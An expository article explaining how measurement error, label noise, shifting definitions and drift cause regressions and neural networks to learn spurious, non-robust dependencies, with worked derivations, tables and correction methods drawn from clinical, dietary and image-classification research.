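# How Noisy and Inconsistent Training Data Lead Models to Learn Dependencies That Break

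## Background: faults in data and dependencies that break

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes, then applies it to new cases where only the inputs are known. Whether the rule is a regression with two coefficients or a neural network with billions, training fits it to the records as they stand, including their errors, changes of definition and the quirks of the measuring instruments. A rule can therefore predict well on those records while depending on a pattern that holds only as long as the record-keeping stays the same. Statisticians have studied one part of this problem, measurement error, for more than a century. Machine-learning researchers usually discuss the problem as spurious correlation and distribution shift.

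One logistic regression model for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, uses sex, age at diagnosis and family history to estimate the chance that a patient with bowel cancer carries one of the responsible mutations. The family history score adds one for each affected first-degree relative (parent, sibling or child) and a half for each affected second-degree relative, such as an aunt or a grandfather. A busy clinic might record only first-degree relatives, which would give a shorter score. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, tested this change on the records of 19,866 patients. A model trained and tested on the shorter score did almost as well as one trained and tested on the full score. Given one carrier and one non-carrier, it put the carrier at higher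 risk 77% of the time, compared with 78% for the full score. A model trained on the full score and then given the shorter one still ranked patients nearly as well, but it underestimated their risk. The actual odds of a mutation were about one and a half times the predicted odds. The patients were the same, but the change in scoring had lowered their average score for bowel cancer in the family from 0.64 to 0.45.

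In another trial, the researchers used a model for ovarian cancer that had been trained with the diameter of a tumour's solid part capped at 50 mm. When they left out the cap when applying the model, as a hospital could easily do by oversight, the errors went in the opposite direction, and the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The study changed one input at a time in simple regressions, and the researchers expected the ranking of patients to suffer more where several inputs change together.

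### What training rewards

Training chooses, among the rules a model can express, the one with the smallest average error over the $n$ training cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the recorded inputs of case $i$, $y_i$ for its recorded outcome, $f$ for the rule and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong prediction. Researchers call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. An input gains influence over the rule whenever it lowers this sum, regardless of why it helps. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes training data as a static snapshot of the world. The usual test of a cause is to change one thing and watch what follows, and nobody can do that with a snapshot.

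Their illustration is the tide. The phase of the moon drives the tidal range and also drives how bright the night is, so brightness and tide go together although neither acts on the other. With one further influence on brightness drawn in, the causal diagram looks like this:

```
moon phase ───► tidal range (the outcome)
    │
    └─────────► brightness at night ◄─── cloud
```

An arrow means that changing the thing at its tail changes the thing at its head. Moon phase is a *causal feature*, an input that influences the outcome. Floodlights would make the beach brighter without moving the water, so brightness is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the outcome in the training data without causing it and may stop predicting it elsewhere.

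Suppose a model predicts tidal range from the brightness of the night alone, and its training data come from clear nights. Tidal range is largest at full moon and new moon, so the model would learn that very bright nights and very dark nights both mean a large range. It would do well on other clear nights. In an overcast month every night is dark, so the model would predict a large range every time. An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, year or instrument. Here, clear nights and overcast nights are two environments. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training conditions, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from changed conditions. A *non-robust dependency* is a learned link that fails when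 the conditions behind the training data change.

In image tasks, causation often runs from the object to the features. Bell and Wang retell a standard case in which a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, with cows on pasture and camels in the desert, tends to mistake a cow against a yellow background for a camel. The animal produces its own pixels, so no pixel causes the label. In such tasks, the features that the object produces, such as its shape, take the place of causal features. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) call these invariant features in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*.

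Sreekumar and Boddeti also studied when ordinary training relies on the wrong feature. They generated points on a plane, with one coordinate set by the label and the other by a second variable that depended on the label. In some cases they broke that dependence by setting the second variable independently. When the groups of points were well separated, ordinary training learned to use the right coordinate until the dependence held in about 99% of cases. They then let the groups overlap, so that the right coordinate no longer fully determined the label. Models then used the other coordinate too, especially when few cases broke the dependence, and larger models were more prone to this than smaller ones. Noise in a reliable feature can produce this kind of overlap. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, but they show one way a fault in the data can lead a model to use a spurious feature.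 The fault makes the better feature less predictive, and training compensates by using other features that predict the label.

### Four faults

Write $X$ for the true value of an input and $W$ for the value in the record. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe a wide range of recording errors with one line:

$$W = \psi + \theta X + \varepsilon$$

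The term $\psi$ is a constant shift, $\theta$ a stretching or squeezing of the scale, and $\varepsilon$ random scatter. All three may differ between people who have the outcome and people who do not, for example when patients who have fallen ill search their memories harder than healthy ones. Four faults need separate names (the weight, hypertension and glucose examples come from the same paper):

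- Measurement noise is random error in the recorded value of an input. Someone who steps on the same scale twice gets two slightly different weights.
- Label noise is error in the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. A clerk enters a patient who has the disease as healthy.
- One quantity can enter the record under several definitions. One hospital counts hypertension as a blood pressure of at least 140/90 without medication, another as the use of pressure-lowering drugs.
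- A reference point, meaning the baseline, threshold or standard against which someone records a value, can move. A laboratory replaces its glucose monitor with another manufacturer's, and every reading shifts by the same amount.

Mixed definitions and moved reference points are easy to miss because the database column keeps its name. Li and Plebani (2026) warn in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a model trained on one laboratory method may fail on another, even when the substance and unit have the same label. They also warn that reagent lots and analysers change while a model is in use.

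*Drift* is change over time in inputs, in reference points or in the relation between inputs and outcome. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where their relation to the outcome changes. Its example of concept drift is the Covid-19 pandemic, when patients with milder cases stayed away from hospitals, admissions shifted towards high-risk patients, and models of hospital occupancy became less accurate. The numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause of a shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that inputs may look different because the patients differ or because the inputs were measured differently.

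### Noise in an input and noise in the outcome

In an ordinary regression with one input, $Y = \alpha + \beta X + e$, the term $e$ collects everything else that affects the outcome. If the recorded outcome is $Y + u$ instead of $Y$, where $u$ is random noise unrelated to $X$, the noise becomes part of $e$. The fitted line varies more from sample to sample, but its slope is still right on average.

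Noise in $X$, by contrast, makes the fitted line too flat, by a factor that depends on how much of the recorded variation is noise. Among people with a very high recorded blood pressure, some truly have very high pressure, and others have moderately high pressure and an upward error on the day. The group's outcomes are therefore milder on average than the readings suggest. At the low end, outcomes are worse on average than the readings suggest. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample does not correct the slope and only narrows the uncertainty around the wrong value. With unreliable measurements, they add, it can take 50 times as many observations or more just to recover the lost precision.

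This contrast does not always hold. When inputs are correlated, noise in one tends to distort the coefficients of the others too, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains. The estimated relation of interest may then shrink, grow or stay the same, according to *Random measurement error*. Noise in the outcome leaves the slope unbiased only if it is unrelated to the inputs; *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) notes that other kinds of error in the outcome do bias a linear model.

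The reassurance does not apply to yes-or-no labels either. If 10% of such labels are flipped at random, two groups with true rates of 20% and 60% will appear to have rates of 26% and 58%, so the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 32. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) treats the harder case in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the inputs. A flexible model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

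All of this assumes *classical error*, in which the recorded value scatters around the true one. In *Berkson error*, the true value scatters around the recorded one, as when researchers assign everyone on a contaminated island the island's average radiation dose. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* shows that Berkson error leaves a linear slope unbiased but reduces the study's statistical power.

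A slope that is too flat as an estimate of a causal effect can be exactly right for prediction, because future readings will be noisy too and the flatter line gives the best guess from a noisy reading. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, state that the amount of error has to stay similar for this to hold. In simulations by Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, a one-input model with equal noise in training and in use ranked a random pair correctly 70% of the time in both, and its predicted risks were well calibrated, meaning that they matched the observed frequencies. When the noise grew after training, correct rankings fell from about 75% to 66% and the predicted risks became far too extreme. When the noise shrank, as it would with a better instrument, correct rankings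 rose from 66% to 75%, but the predicted risks became far too cautious, bunched around the average.

### Reliance and causation

Anyone who can run a model can test whether it relies on a feature by altering the input and watching the prediction. This test doesn't show whether the feature causes the outcome. Raising the brightness value in the tide model changes the predicted range, but lighting up the actual beach doesn't change the tide.

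Readers can easily confuse the two questions when they use a *feature attribution* method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They may take the highest-scoring feature for a cause. Li and Plebani make this point about SHAP and LIME, two common attribution methods, arguing that explaining a single prediction is not the same as understanding causal validity.

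The Lynch model relies on family history for good reason, but an aunt's cancer does not cause a patient's mutation. A mutation that runs in the family causes both the aunt's cancer and the patient's test result. Family history is therefore a spurious feature by the causal definition, even though the biology linking it to the outcome is about as stable as such links get. The dependency broke because of how family history was counted. Features that do cause the outcome can fail in the same way. Luijken and colleagues gave the example of a model for type 2 diabetes that uses body mass index, a measure of excess weight, which plausibly contributes to the disease. They supposed that researchers had measured people's height and weight, while clinics would ask patients to report theirs. In their separate simulations, every change in how an input was measured made the predictions wrong on average.

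### Senses of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them closely and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. They apply all four to a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, which had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hospitals place the token slightly differently, so its position was a clue to how common the disease was at each hospital.

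In other cases, a dependency meets some of the grounds for being called spurious but not others. A faint texture that no radiologist would notice may be a true and lasting sign of disease, and the brightness of the night predicts the tide well enough under a clear sky and harms nobody. Bell and Wang conclude that the term mostly reflects what a developer intended. That is a fair description of how people use it, but it makes cases hard to compare when developers have different aims.

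Below, "spurious" keeps its causal sense, and "non-robust" separately describes a dependency that fails under change. The drawback is that calling a dependency spurious requires knowing the causal structure or arguing for it, and training data alone seldom settle it.

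## A true cause measured with noise

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) analyze a linear regression whose causal structure is specified in advance. It has two inputs, only one of which affects the outcome. With exact measurements, the regression gives the other input no weight, but random error in the recorded cause is enough to make that weight nonzero.

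A dietary example that Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) use in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* helps to keep the symbols apart. Let $y$ be a person's blood pressure, $x_1$ the person's true sodium intake and $x_2$ the energy intake. Suppose that a fondness for packaged food, $z$, raises both intakes, and that energy intake has no effect of its own on blood pressure. (Real diets are messier.) Nobody records $z$. With every variable expressed as a deviation from its average, the model is

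$$x_1 = bz + u_1,\qquad x_2 = cz + u_2,\qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The path coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ give the change in one variable when its cause changes by one unit. The $u$ terms are separate, unrelated influences on each variable. The variances of $z$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are $\sigma_z^2$, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$.

```
        ┌───► x1 (sodium) ───► y (blood pressure)
        │      │
z ──────┤      └───► W (recorded sodium) ◄─── noise
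        │
        └───► x2 (energy)
```

Sodium is the causal feature here and energy the spurious one. Energy intake still correlates with blood pressure, because both depend on $z$.

### How noise moves the weight

Least-squares regression picks the two weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. For the weight on $x_2$ the solution is

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)^2}$$

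where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two variables move together. Blood pressure responds only to sodium, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y) = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$. Put these into the top line and its two halves cancel. The weight on $x_2$ is zero, and the weight on $x_1$ comes out as $a$, the true effect.

Now let the record hold $W = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, unrelated to everything else. The error leaves all the covariances alone. It changes only one quantity in the formula, the variance of the sodium measurement, which grows from $\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$ to $\mathrm{Var}(x_1)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The two halves of the top line no longer cancel, and what remains is $a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2) = bc\,\sigma_z^2$, the weights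 become

$$\beta_1 = \frac{a\,D}{D + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 V_2},\qquad \beta_2 = \frac{a\,b\,c\,\sigma_z^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{D + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 V_2}$$

$$V_2 = c^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_2^2,\qquad D = \sigma_z^2\,(b^2\sigma_2^2 + c^2\sigma_1^2) + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$$

$V_2$ is the variance of $x_2$. $D$ is the denominator of the noise-free formula, and it measures how much the two inputs vary independently. When the inputs are nearly copies of each other, $D$ is close to zero and even a little noise moves most of the weight.

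The numerator of $\beta_2$ is a product, so the spurious feature gets no weight if any factor is zero: if sodium has no effect ($a$), if the hidden factor doesn't affect one of the inputs ($b$ or $c$) or doesn't vary ($\sigma_z^2$), or if the measurement is exact ($\sigma_\varepsilon^2$). The sign of $\beta_2$ depends on the signs of $a$, $b$ and $c$. As the noise grows without limit, $\beta_1$ approaches zero and $\beta_2$ approaches $abc\,\sigma_z^2/V_2$, the slope from a regression on $x_2$ alone.

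If every path coefficient and every variance except $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 1, then $D = 3$ and $V_2 = 2$, and the weights are $3/(3+2\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(3+2\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its recorded variance that comes from real differences, which here is $2/(2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$.

| Noise variance | Reliability of $W$ | Weight on $W$ | Weight on $x_2$ |
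|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4.9 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| without limit | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

In this example, the regression uses $x_2$ to estimate $x_1$ more accurately. Someone with a high sodium reading may just have had an upward error that day. If their energy intake is also high, a truly high sodium intake becomes more likely. The best linear estimate of true sodium from $W$ and $x_2$ is $0.6W + 0.2x_2$, and because $a = 1$, this is also the best prediction of blood pressure.

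Noise levels like those in the table are common. Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, estimated reliabilities in UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 adults that measured some of them again later. The median reliability was 0.64 for variables from the first visit, 0.85 for medical imaging and 0.35 for 24-hour diet recall. Body mass index had a reliability of 0.93, and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, had a reliability of 0.29. In the worked example, a cause recorded that poorly would get less weight than the feature that has no effect.

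### When the hidden link reverses

In the training conditions, the model with weights 0.6 and 0.2 has a mean squared error of 1.60, and a model that uses only the noisy sodium reading has an error of 1.67. Anyone comparing the two on held-out data from the same population would therefore choose the two-input model.

If both models are applied to a population where people fond of packaged food eat less overall, $c$ changes from 1 to −1. Sodium affects blood pressure as before, and the sodium readings are no noisier. But a high energy intake now indicates a low sodium intake, while the two-input model still adds 0.2 for each unit of energy, so its error rises to 1.92. The sodium-only model's error stays at 1.67 because it doesn't depend on $c$. The two-input model is now the less accurate of the two, and it would be even if the link between energy and sodium merely disappeared ($c = 0$), which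 would make its error 1.72.

Whether the two-input model was a mistake depends on what fraction of future cases come from the reversed population. If it is less than about a fifth, the model still has the lower average error. A modeller cannot estimate that fraction from the training data.

As with a single noisy input, more data from the training population would not help. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how this affects significance tests. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which vanished when the researchers adjusted for the recorded temperature. When they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions,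 the test result wrongly implied that ice cream sales helped to predict deaths, though the test is supposed to have a false positive rate of 5%. The rate approaches 100% as samples grow, because the remaining correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample.

Zoh and colleagues show that when only the measurement of the true cause gets worse, the false association always gets stronger, so a very poor measurement is no safer than a fair one. Westfall and Yarkoni report that false findings are most frequent at middling reliability, but Zoh and colleagues trace this to an assumption that both inputs are equally noisy.

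The two results fit together because noise in the spurious feature has the opposite effect to noise in the true cause. Adding noise to $x_2$ shifts weight back towards sodium when the sodium reading is noisy, and changes nothing when that reading is exact, because $x_2$ then has no weight. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 5 to the energy reading raises the weight on sodium from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the weight on energy from 0.2 to 0.05. The training error rises slightly, from 1.60 to 1.65, but the error after the reversal falls from 1.92 to 1.72. A modeller who already suspects a particular feature could deliberately add noise to it and accept slightly lower training accuracy.

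### The flattened slope, in regressions and networks

With sodium as the only input, the slope is $2/3$ instead of 1. Statisticians call this flattening *attenuation*. The general formula for one input is

$$\text{fitted slope} = a\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

so the fitted slope is the true slope times the reliability. Noise with a tenth of the spread of the true values, measured in standard deviations, costs about 1% of the slope. Noise with a third of the spread costs 10%, and noise with the same spread costs half. In the two-input model the weight on sodium falls a little further, from 0.67 to 0.60, because $x_2$ takes over part of the work.

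A more flexible model has the same problem. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a small neural network, with over 4,000 parameters, on 1,000 examples of the relation $y = 2x$ with noise added to $x$. Ting then measured the slope of the predictions against the true outcomes, where 1 would mean no flattening. The slope was about 0.9 when the true values had three times the spread of the noise, 0.5 when the spreads were equal and 0.1 when the noise had about three times the spread of the true values. Linear regression gave the same slopes. Penalising large weights, a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise, made no difference at any strength Ting tried.

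In astronomy, Ting's field, the practical worry is that rare objects will look ordinary. In simulated spectra with 10% noise and ten informative pixels, a network would estimate a star's metal content at about −1.5 on a logarithmic scale when the true value is −2. That error could put an old star from the galaxy's halo into the wrong population.

### When the label causes the features

So far the inputs have caused the outcome. In many tasks the arrows run the other way, as when an animal produces its own pixels, and researchers call such tasks *anticausal*. Kaushik and colleagues were interested in film reviews. A reviewer's actual opinion, $y$, shapes words such as "excellent" and "awful", $x_1$. The film's genre, $q$, shapes words such as "horror" and "romance", $x_2$. Opinion and genre go together in the training reviews because of some hidden factor $z$:

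$$y = bz + u_y,\qquad q = az + u_q,\qquad x_1 = dy + u_1,\qquad x_2 = cq + u_2$$

Here regression gives weight to the genre words even when every word is recorded perfectly. With all coefficients and variances at 1, the weights are 0.625 on the opinion words and 0.125 on the genre words. Two reviewers who liked a film equally will not praise it equally. Because of this scatter, $u_1$, the opinion words leave some doubt about the opinion, and genre reduces that doubt a little. In the formula for the weight on $x_2$, the variance of $u_1$ replaces the earlier $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and recording errors add their variance to that of $u_1$. Adding recording noise of variance 1 changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.18.

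Reversing the link between $z$ and genre has the same kind of effect as in the dietary case. The model that uses both kinds of words has a training error of 0.63, and the model that uses only opinion words has 0.67. After the reversal, the first model's error rises to 0.81 and the second's stays at 0.67. Better instruments could therefore, in principle, remove all the weight on the spurious feature in the causal setting, but only the part due to recording errors in the anticausal setting.

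### Repair by measuring twice

Statisticians have a long-standing method for correcting for recording errors. If each person, or a subset of people, has two sodium readings with independent errors of the same variance, the true intake cancels out of the difference between the readings. This leaves only the errors, so half the variance of the difference estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. *A Linear Errors-in-Variables Model with Unknown Heteroscedastic Measurement Errors* (2023) sets out the general version, known as moment correction.

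In the worked example, the recorded variance of sodium is 3, and the differences between the two readings give a noise variance of 1. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 2, the variance of true sodium, and using that value in the regression formula returns the weights to 1 and 0. Averaging the two readings would be simpler, but it only halves the noise variance and leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.125.

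*Regression calibration* gives the same answer by a different method. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes it as probably the most common correction. The analyst regresses the repeat reading on the original reading and the other inputs, uses the result to estimate each person's true intake, and puts that estimate into the main regression in place of the reading. In the worked example the estimate is $0.6W + 0.2x_2$, the same estimate the uncorrected regression was already making. With this estimate in the main regression, $x_2$ adds no further information and gets zero weight.

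The repaired weights give the causal effect of sodium, but as with a single input, they do not always give the best predictions. The table shows the mean squared error of three sets of weights when the model in use receives noisy sodium readings and when it receives exact ones.

| Weights on sodium and energy | Noisy, link as in training | Noisy, link reversed | Exact, link as in training | Exact, link reversed |
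|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (uncorrected) | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| 0.67 and 0 (sodium only) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1 and 0 (repaired) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repaired weights are the best available once a clinic has an accurate instrument. With single noisy readings they are the worst, even after the link reverses, because using them means treating each reading as exact.

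Regression calibration can avoid this trade-off. It splits the model into a part that estimates true sodium from the readings and a part that predicts blood pressure from true sodium. Only the first part depends on $c$. A clinic in the reversed population could refit that part with its own repeat sodium readings, without measuring anyone's blood pressure. The estimate would become $0.6W - 0.2x_2$, and the error would return to 1.60. This works only if sodium has the same effect on blood pressure in both populations.

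Ting extends the classical correction to neural networks. The method estimates each true input along with the network's weights, penalizing estimates that are too far from the measured value. With a single input, the flattening disappeared on average even when the noise and the true values had the same spread. With three correlated inputs at that noise level, the slope of predictions against true outcomes rose only from about 0.2 to 0.7. The user has to supply the noise levels, and setting them too low leaves some of the flattening.

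### What the repair assumes

According to Keogh and White, the basic correction requires errors that average zero, have the same variance for everyone, and are unrelated to the true value, the other inputs and the outcome. The errors in a person's two readings must also be unrelated to each other. An analyst can partly check the equal-variance condition by plotting the spread of each pair of readings against its average, but can't detect a constant shift, a stretched scale or an error that recurs in the same person by repeating the same measurement.

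Recurring errors are likely in dietary data. Someone who forgets to mention snacks in one interview will probably forget them in the next, and *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) warns of such correlated errors in survey answers generally. If the errors in the two sodium readings have a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance estimated from their differences is 0.5 instead of 1. The correction then goes only halfway, giving weights of 0.75 and 0.125, and the analyst sees no sign of the problem.

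People's ranks barely changed between repeat readings of seated height in UK Biobank, but the overall level shifted because staff had used more of the taller seating boxes at the second visit. Rutter and colleagues could see the problem only because the mix of boxes had changed. With the same mix at both visits, the levels would have matched. The visits were also years apart, so some of what counts as noise in their figures is real change in people's bodies. Counting that change as noise is appropriate for a study of someone's usual level, but it overstates the instrument's error on the day.

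Most researchers don't correct for measurement error even when they know about it, partly because they often lack the extra data, according to *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026). Even in UK Biobank, where the data existed, Rutter and colleagues found only four papers that had used the repeat measurements, although the study had produced more than 4,600 publications. Rutter and colleagues' own corrections strengthened the links between three blood measures and mortality. Correcting smoking and body mass index, which they had included as background factors, made no difference to the results. Both have high reliability, and at that level the spurious feature in the worked example also gets little weight.

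### Beyond two inputs and a straight line

The derivation covers a linear model with one hidden factor and well-behaved noise. Noise distorts curved relations in other ways. Keogh and White note, for example, that it makes them look straighter than they are. Errors that depend on the true value or on the outcome can bias a slope in either direction.

Kaushik and colleagues wanted to explain the behaviour of text classifiers. These don't fit the model neatly, because the words of a review are recorded accurately. They argue that a deep network trained on limited data learns an imperfect internal version of the relevant features, and that this has an effect "analogous to learning with observation noise". They call the analysis speculative, and they tested its predictions by replacing words in reviews with random ones.

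Ting's experiments give more direct evidence about networks, though they covered only small ones with noise in the inputs. The flattening was weaker when several inputs shared one underlying signal, because combining them averaged out much of their independent noise. At the highest noise level tested, Ting's formula gives a slope of about 0.22 with three inputs and 0.74 with thirty. The network used correlated inputs to make up for noise, as the regression did with energy intake. This did no harm in Ting's data because every input kept its link to the signal.

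## Noisy labels in digit and satellite images

A linear regression largely averages out random errors in a numerical outcome. A large neural network can instead fit every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, which researchers call *interpolation*. Models that do best under the training conditions often also do best elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that interpolating wrong labels can reverse this pattern.

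In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On most datasets, the models fell close to a rising line once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies. In one test, they trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and used images from 2016 to 2018 as out-of-distribution data. In-distribution accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. Stopping training early or using fewer images moved models along the same line. One exception was a test on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%.

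When the line rises, a developer can pick the model with the best in-distribution accuracy and expect it to perform well on other data. A rising line is also hard to reconcile with heavy reliance on spurious features, because a feature that helps in training and misleads afterwards should produce a falling line. Falling lines were scarce, and many researchers took this to mean that such features rarely matter in practice.

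### Coloured digits and planted regions

Sanyal and colleagues first tested networks on telling whether a handwritten digit was less than 5. They flipped some of the training labels at random. They also coloured the digits, linking colour to label for 35% of the digits in one training environment, 70% in another and 10% in the out-of-distribution test data, where every label was correct. They trained networks of many widths until each had fitted all its training labels. With little label noise, networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution, but with more noise they were less accurate out-of-distribution.

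The second experiment used satellite images from the same collection for which Miller and colleagues had found results close to a straight line. Sanyal and colleagues kept five labels and paired each with a region, such as military facilities with Asia and smokestacks with Europe. In the training data, 90% of the images followed this pairing. They then added label noise with a probability of 50%. If the errors are spread evenly over five labels, the right label is still the most common, so a network can learn the task. They fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and tested them on the collection's later images, without the planted pairing.

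Among networks that had fitted every noisy label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Without added noise, the correlation was positive, even with the planted spurious link. It was weaker but still positive among networks that had not fully fitted the noisy labels because they were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early. With noise but no planted link, the correlation was close to zero. In these images, noise was enough to remove the usual positive correlation, but making it negative also required the planted link and a complete fit.

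### How a memorised label does harm

Suppose a handwritten 3 is wrongly labelled "5 or more". It is shaped like hundreds of correctly labelled 3s, so no rule based on shape can fit this label without getting the others wrong. Training still pushes the network to fit the label, which it can do only by using details that set this image apart, such as a speck in one corner or an unusual slant. Sanyal and colleagues call features that are irrelevant to the task *nuisance features*. An image has so many of them that some combination will single out almost any training example.

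A model that memorises one wrong label this way puts a little weight on several nuisance features, and after thousands of wrong labels it has put weight on many. This does limited damage on new images from the same source, because the nuisance features vary at random and their contributions mostly cancel. But a change of conditions can shift many of these features at once. For example, a new camera might alter the texture of every picture. If the shifts happen to push the model towards the wrong digit, their contributions add up and can outweigh the digit's shape.

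A spurious feature such as colour can make the problem worse. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and Sanyal and colleagues argue that this leaves the harder, reliable ones underused, so that they too behave like nuisance features. There may be a further reason in the digit experiment, where the researchers appear to have assigned colours after flipping labels. If so, colour, unlike shape, would help to predict the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

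Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, identify another way in which label noise favours a spurious feature, and it comes down to counting exceptions. Take 1,000 training digits whose colour agrees with the true label 90% of the time. With perfect labels, a rule based on shape has no exceptions to memorise and a rule based on colour has 100. Now flip a quarter of the labels at random. The shape rule has 250 exceptions. The colour rule has 300, made up of 225 digits with a matching colour and a flipped label and 75 with a mismatched colour and an unflipped label. Its disadvantage has halved, from 100 exceptions to 50. For $n$ cases, an agreement rate $r$ and a noise rate $\eta$, the disadvantage is

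$$n(1-r)(1-2\eta)$$

Memorising exceptions takes extra weight, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find the solution with the smallest weights overall. If the colour rule is simpler and needs less weight, the model may still learn it even if it leaves slightly more exceptions to memorise. Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear classifiers with more parameters than training cases.

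### The theorem

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a result about linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. In their setting, a few signal features determine the true label completely, and the shift affects only nuisance features. Let $m$ be the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight, $\hat w_i$ the weight on one of them and $\nu_i$ the average amount by which that feature shifts. The theorem has three conditions:

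1. The nuisance weights in use are neither negligible nor huge: $\tau \le |\hat w_i| \le M$.
2. On average, the shift runs against the weights: $-\sum_i \hat w_i \nu_i \ge \gamma \sum_i |\hat w_i|$, with $\gamma > 0$.
3. The positive scores before the shift are not too large: $\hat w \cdot x \le m\tau\gamma$.

If the features shift independently, with random scatter $\sigma$ around their averages, and $C$ is the largest positive score, then for any case $x$ with a positive score and a random shift $\delta$

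$$\Pr\big(\hat w\cdot(x+\delta)\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

The probability that the shift pushes the score to the wrong side of zero approaches 1 as $\Gamma$ grows. This happens because the shift lowers the score by at least $m\tau\gamma$ on average, which is proportional to the number of nuisance features $m$, while the random scatter in the total is at most about $\sigma M\sqrt m$, which grows only with the square root of $m$.

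Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1 and the features have mean zero and variance 0.1. With 40 such features, their contributions to a score typically total about 0.2 in either direction. If each feature then shifts by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, the total averages −1. With ten features, the typical total is 0.1 before the shift and the average is −0.25 after it. A case that scored 0.5 on its signal alone would usually still be classified correctly with ten features but misclassified with 40, although the two classifiers would differ little on ordinary data.

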